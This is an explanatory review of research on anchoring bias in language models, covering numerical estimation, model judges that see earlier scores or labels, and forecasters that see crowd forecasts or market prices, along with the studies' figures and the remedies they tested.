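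In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo measured how much the anchor contributes to a model's output compared with the rest of the prompt. He split each prompt into four fields: an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. He ran the models on all 16 combinations of these fields and calculated the average change in the log-probability of each possible answer when the anchor was added, which is called a Banzhaf value. In GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, higher anchors mostly raised the estimate, but the anchor's measured contribution often fell.

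Valencia-Clavijo averaged the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers from 0% to 100%. An anchor that made high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amount would raise the estimate but leave the average contribution at zero. The average can therefore miss anchoring, which depends on which answers become more likely.

### Are stronger models more anchored?

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that stronger models are more consistently anchored. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a prediction game, 30 times per condition. Every prompt contained a background hint, and the anchored versions added a second hint that was either low or high. For example, one question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on an upcoming Sunday. The background hint gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the second hint was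 a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F from someone at the game company, which Lou and Sun treat as an expert opinion.

Lou and Sun compared each model's answers under the two anchors for the 54 questions with a relevant background hint. By their count, the difference was in the opposite direction to the anchors in only 11 of 162 cases, nine of them from GPT-3.5. Although GPT-3.5 followed the anchors less consistently, its average answer moved further toward the anchor than GPT-4o's on 29 of the 42 questions whose second hint was a fact, according to their figures. GPT-3.5's answers also varied more, which makes its average less reliable and more likely to move away from the anchor by chance.

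Without the second hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same answer all 30 times, which looks like high certainty. In the Ottawa case, for example, GPT-4 always answered 68, the figure in the background hint. The second hint still changed the models' answers, so certainty based on one clue in the prompt apparently offers little protection against another.

Huang and colleagues found that larger models were less susceptible. Their SynAnchors dataset has 60 questions in which the model first judges whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor, and 40 in which an irrelevant number comes before the question. They tested 11 models and counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and above a minimum size. The share ranged from 22% to 60.5%. Some of their results were:

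| Model | Anchored after a comparison (%) | Anchored after an irrelevant number (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

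The improvement is much larger for irrelevant numbers than for comparisons, where the anchor was within a factor of two of the true value and could be mistaken for a hint. Some of the improvement for irrelevant numbers may reflect more consistent answers rather than less anchoring, because that test did not check whether answers moved toward the anchor.

This explains much of the conflict with Lou and Sun, whose anchors were nearly all informative. A model that gets better at judging relevance should ignore a number from a slot machine more often and follow one from a weather forecaster more consistently. The studies also used different measures, with Lou and Sun looking at the direction of the shift and Huang and colleagues counting large effects. Neither result implies that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-3.5 at ignoring an uninformative number.

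### Does reasoning help?

The two reasoning models did best in Huang and colleagues' test, but not by much. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 comparison questions and GPT-4o on 22. GPT-4o did slightly better with irrelevant numbers. The reasoning models are also large, so comparing them with the small models is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested reasoning in price negotiations. One model played the seller of a Craigslist item and another played the buyer, with 322 negotiations per condition. In the anchored condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In a third condition, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They scored each deal on a scale where 1 was the buyer's target price and 0 was the highest price the buyer should accept.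 The table shows how much the buyer's score fell compared with negotiations without the tactic.

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment with a seller's target of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530, a loss of 0.40 corresponds to about $286. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less susceptible. That is true of QwQ in both conditions, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless it had a warning. Varying the buyer's personality made no significant difference.

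An opening offer is an informative anchor because it reveals something about what the seller wants. It also changes the bargaining, since even a buyer immune to anchoring could pay more to a seller who starts higher and concedes slowly. The losses therefore probably overstate the effect of anchoring on the buyer's judgement.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* has a cleaner comparison because it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. None of the study's reasoning models, including these two, became less anchored as they reasoned more. But the test had only five anchoring questions, all about managerial decisions, and the models did not reason for long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average regardless of the limit the researcher set, and Claude at most about 620.

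The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker than the headline results suggest. QwQ had extra training as well as longer reasoning, and either could explain its advantage over Qwen2.5. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off isolates the effect better. Such comparisons have shown no benefit so far, but none has used both long reasoning and a large set of irrelevant anchors.

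### Remedies

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt on the 12 questions with expert predictions, asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), to set out general principles first, to reflect on their answer, or to ignore the prediction. The anchoring effect remained significant in 95 of 96 tests. On one question with predictions 8 units apart, GPT-4's answers differed by 7.47 under the original prompt and by exactly 8 when it was told to ignore the prediction. That instruction still described the prediction as coming from an expert, which may have weakened its effect.

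Giving GPT-4 both predictions worked better, but only in some cases. On the Ottawa question, with chain-of-thought and one prediction, it answered about 61 or 76, depending on which one it saw. With both, it answered 68.5, close to its original 68. The same happened on all eight questions where the predictions lay on either side of the original answer. On the other four, its answer with both predictions fell between the two anchored answers and far from the original, because multiple hints help only when their errors cancel out. Lou and Sun compared these answers with the model's original answers rather than actual outcomes, so the result does not show that the forecasts improved.

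Huang and colleagues tested a wider set of remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of all SynAnchors questions that remained anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Add background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Ask for a second, better answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Train on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
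| Ask for independent criteria first | 24.7 | 40.8 |

Several remedies increased anchoring. Background knowledge may have hurt Llama because it often brings in another number, such as the number of UK households for a question about plastic waste. Asking the model to set its own criteria before answering helped Llama most, but only on the comparison questions. When the numbers were irrelevant, this remedy raised the anchored share from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen.

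Another option is to draw the model's attention to the anchor. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asking models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five questions. The reduction was only about a tenth of the effect and fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Huang and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where it was anchored. The two findings are compatible, because a model may mention a number more often when it is relying on it.

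Jhang gave models a number that the prompt described as random, then asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single answer. The average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for GPT-OSS-120B. These results are descriptive, without formal tests, but they are a reason to try a remedy on the model in question before relying on it, especially if the number had little effect on that model to begin with. When someone can tell that a number is irrelevant, the safest course is to delete it from the prompt, which recreates the control condition.

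## What does anchoring mean for models used as judges and forecasters?

Deleting a plainly irrelevant number from a prompt is easy. But when a language model grades other models' work or forecasts events, the prompt often includes a relevant number, such as an earlier grade or the current betting odds. Seeing that number may well make the model's answer more accurate, but it also makes the answer less independent, and people often ask for a second judgement because they want an independent one.

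### Earlier scores

A model judge is a language model that scores or classifies outputs, often those of other models. Companies use model judges to filter content and to decide whether a draft needs another revision. When a judge scores a revised draft, the previous score may still be in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the previous score affects the new one.

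The researchers used 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote all of them, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the control condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second condition added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99 because a text that had passed would not come back for another round. They made 100 calls for every combination of model, text and condition at each of four randomness settings. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

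| Model | Change in score with a prior score | Change in share of answers accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though it was tiny for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's fall was the largest and varied the most from text to text, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points. None of the eight models is a current leading model.

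It is harder to say whether the judges made a mistake. The prior score was random, but the prompt presented it as a genuine evaluation, so based on the prompt, it was an informative anchor that deserved some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore describe their result as a loss of independence and do not claim that the models knowingly follow random numbers.

If the judges were using the prior score as evidence, a 1.0 should lower their scores more than a 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, chosen because it showed a strong effect. The average score was 5.00 in the control condition, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 93% to zero whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The presence of an earlier score apparently mattered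 more than its value.

That conclusion depends on the first digit of the score, which would not show a difference between 4.2 and 4.6. On another text, a summary, the value of the prior score clearly did matter, because GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each additional point of prior score, an anchoring index of 0.27. A straight line through those results gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9, compared with a control score of 4.25. The summary looks like ordinary anchoring, while the creative text looks more like a general penalty for having failed before. Two texts are too few to show which pattern is more common.

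The experiment also lacks a control that would help separate the two. The third condition added both an attempt number and a score, so comparing it with the second condition does not isolate the effect of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that isolating it would take a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place. Testing prior scores above the pass mark would also help, because if they raised the judges' scores, a penalty for earlier failure could not be the whole explanation.

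The effect was weakest on code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. But Kapetanovic and colleagues had only five code-review texts, and the models' responses to them varied a good deal, so an average near zero may hide shifts in both directions. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* also gives reason to doubt that judgements about code are safer. It asked eight models whether a piece of code was vulnerable after telling them that an automated analysis had marked it as safe or as vulnerable. On C and C++ code, six of the models found more of the real flaws after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, and two found fewer. False alarms rose and fell by about as much as correct detections, so the earlier verdict changed how readily the models raised an alarm, not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

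### Second checks and shared errors

A loss of independence matters most when the judge's job is to catch someone else's mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip tested this with 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama-3-8B had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

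GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again. It corrected 48 of the classifier's errors (21.6%) when the prompt left out the old, wrong label, and 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included it. For the messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly in the control condition, but it switched to the wrong label for 17 of them.

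The experiment shows that a second check catches fewer errors when it can see the first result. The check was not very independent to begin with, since GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 66% of the messages the classifier had got wrong, even without seeing the old label. This rose to 82% when the label was in the prompt. These figures do not show that a judge should always ignore an earlier label. In the control condition, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, almost the same number as the old classifier, so a judge meant only to maximize accuracy should have given the old label some weight. The experiment can't show whether genuine labels would have lowered overall accuracy, because the researchers replaced all the correct ones.

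Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the messages. One was chain-of-thought, with a separate analysis of each criterion, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier results.

| Prompt | Errors corrected, no label (%) | Errors corrected, wrong label shown (%) | Accuracy on the other messages, no label (%) | Accuracy on the other messages, wrong label shown (%) | Right answers that became the wrong label shown |
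|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6 | 11.3 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 17 of 167 |
| Chain-of-thought | 36.9 | 22.5 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.7 | 22.5 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 7 of 163 |

When the prompt contained a wrong label, the warning doubled the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected and prevented the overall loss of accuracy on the other messages. Chain-of-thought also doubled the corrections, but it made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the messages that the old classifier had got right, whether or not the prompt included a label.

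On the summary, neither the warning nor chain-of-thought reduced the anchoring effect, partly because both raised the score in the control condition. The prior score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with chain-of-thought. When the prompt included a prior score, the average was 3.82 with the standard prompt, 3.83 with chain-of-thought and 4.04 with the warning, so chain-of-thought did not lower the final score.

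The warning also reduced the anchoring index on this text from 0.27 to about zero, while chain-of-thought raised it to 0.51. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 scored the summary almost half a point lower than it did without the earlier score, an effect that the index alone would miss. Perhaps the warning removed the effect of the earlier score's size but not the effect of mentioning an earlier attempt. These results come from one model and one text, and they are mixed, like those of the remedies for numerical estimates.

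### Counting the crowd twice

In forecasting, the number in the prompt is usually informative. It may be the median forecast of a crowd or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a 70% chance of the event. Such a number combines what many people know, so a forecaster who ignored it would often do worse.

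In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast events from a public tournament, then showed them the median human forecast and let them revise. The revised forecasts were 17% to 28% more accurate than the first ones, but averaging the human and machine forecasts improved accuracy more than letting the models revise.

Averaging a model's forecast with the crowd's works best when the two have different errors, and showing the model the crowd's forecast makes their errors more alike. Suppose the crowd's forecast for an event is 70% and the model's own forecast is 50%. After seeing the crowd's number, the model raises its forecast to 66%. That is 16 of the 20 points toward the crowd, so the crowd's weight w is 0.8 in the weighted average used earlier for numerical estimates. Averaging the model's new forecast with the crowd's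 gives 68%, whereas averaging the two original forecasts would have given 60%.

The difference arises because the crowd counts twice, once directly and once through the model:

average = ½ × crowd + ½ × [(1 − w) × own + w × crowd] = (1 + w)/2 × crowd + (1 − w)/2 × own

With w at 0.8, the crowd gets 90% of the weight and the model 10%, although the person averaging the two forecasts meant to weight them equally. The 68% may still be the better forecast if the crowd is that much better informed. But nobody chose those weights or can work them out without knowing the model's original 50%. The model's 66% also looks like support for the crowd's 70%, even though the model's original forecast was 20 points lower.

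### Models that can see the market

The investment firm Bridgewater measured the benefits of showing a model the market price and of combining the model's forecast with the price afterwards. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several model agents search the news and forecast separately before a supervisor reconciles their answers. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

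On questions from public prediction markets, seeing the market price improved the score from 0.116 to 0.103 for a model without search and from 0.085 to 0.075 for one with search. The price alone, used as the forecast, scored 0.096. The model without search would therefore have scored better by repeating the price it was shown. The model with search did better than the price even without seeing it.

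Alur and colleagues also fitted the best weighted average of their system's forecasts and the market price. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111 (lower is better), but a mixture of about one third system and two thirds price scored 0.106. A forecaster that is worse than the market can therefore improve on it if it has information the price lacks. On an easier set of 76 questions, the system alone scored 0.075, the price 0.097 and the mixture 0.079, so the mixture was no better than the system alone.

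The more closely a model follows a price it has seen, the less it can add to that price. In the Prophet Arena benchmark, models forecast events on the prediction market Kalshi, with recent news and current prices in every prompt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the report on the benchmark, plots the models' forecasts against the prices for outcomes that came true. Most models stayed close to the market price but were more cautious when that price implied near certainty, especially Llama 4 Scout. They may not have weighed the price independently, though, because Alur and colleagues found that models tend to hedge toward 50% in general.

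Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. A model that only copied the market price would also have scored 0.187, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting ability that would show up on questions without a market.

The same caution applies to newer systems. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent whose prompt includes the crowd's price "as an anchor", and reports that this substantially improves the agent's results on market questions. The three leading agents that Murphy compares it with also use the crowd's estimate. On 200 market questions, Murphy's agent scored 83.8 and the crowd alone scored 81.5, on an index where 100 is perfect and constant forecasts of 50% score 50.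 The difference was not statistically significant. The agent's clearest advantage was on questions about economic and other data series, which have no market price to follow.

### Starting from the analysts' forecast

Making a model start from an expert forecast can bring its forecasts closer to the experts' without making them more accurate. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, asked 13 models to predict companies' next quarterly earnings per share from their latest reports. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and five were specialised in finance. In one version, the models gave a forecast directly. In the other, they started from the average of the analysts' forecasts and gave only an adjustment, which the researchers added to that average.

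Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against actual earnings. Both versions of the prompt contained the analysts' average, so the comparison shows the effect of having to start from that number, not of seeing it for the first time. The design closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring as adjustment from an initial value. However, the prompt also told the models to keep the adjustment near zero unless the report contained strong evidence, so some of the movement toward the analysts came from following this instruction.

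Wang and colleagues report that the average error rose by 10.8, which is puzzlingly large given that the models could adjust the analysts' figure by no more than 3 in either direction. The analysts' average must have been far from the reported earnings in some cases, and a few extreme ones may dominate the result. Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to such cases. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst hardly changed, while the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points. By staying closer to the consensus, the models apparently lost some of their most accurate forecasts without becoming more accurate in general.

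Warning a model about anchoring does not clearly solve the problem either. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 forecasting questions. The anti-anchoring prompt had no detectable effect on the average Brier score, which differed by 0.001 from that of a plain prompt. It also produced the forecasts closest to 50% of all 38 prompts, with an average distance of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt.

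However, the plain prompt contained no crowd forecast or other number that could act as an anchor, so the test shows only that such a warning does not improve forecasts in general. Another prompt gave the models nearly the opposite instruction, which was to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust from there. A good starting value can be useful, but the prompt's 0.011 improvement in Brier score was not significant after correction for the number of prompts.

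### Safeguards

The evidence favours leaving earlier scores, labels and attempt numbers out of a model judge's prompt. A team that trusts the earlier judge can still combine the two scores afterwards, with weights it has chosen and can check. If the earlier label has to stay in the prompt, a warning may help, as it did with GPT-4.1 on the marketing messages.

For forecasting, the model should answer before it is shown the crowd's number, and someone should record that answer. The model can then be given the number and revise its forecast. Comparing the two answers shows how far the model moved, and questions with known outcomes show whether the revised forecast or a weighted average of the model's first answer and the crowd's number is more accurate. A model with web access may find the market price by itself, so Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets' websites in their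 tests without prices.

Any remedy needs a test on the specific model and task, with a control condition. Without a control, the warning on GPT-4.1's summary would have looked like a success. The test also needs many different texts or questions, because a hundred calls on one text give a precise average for that text but little information about others.
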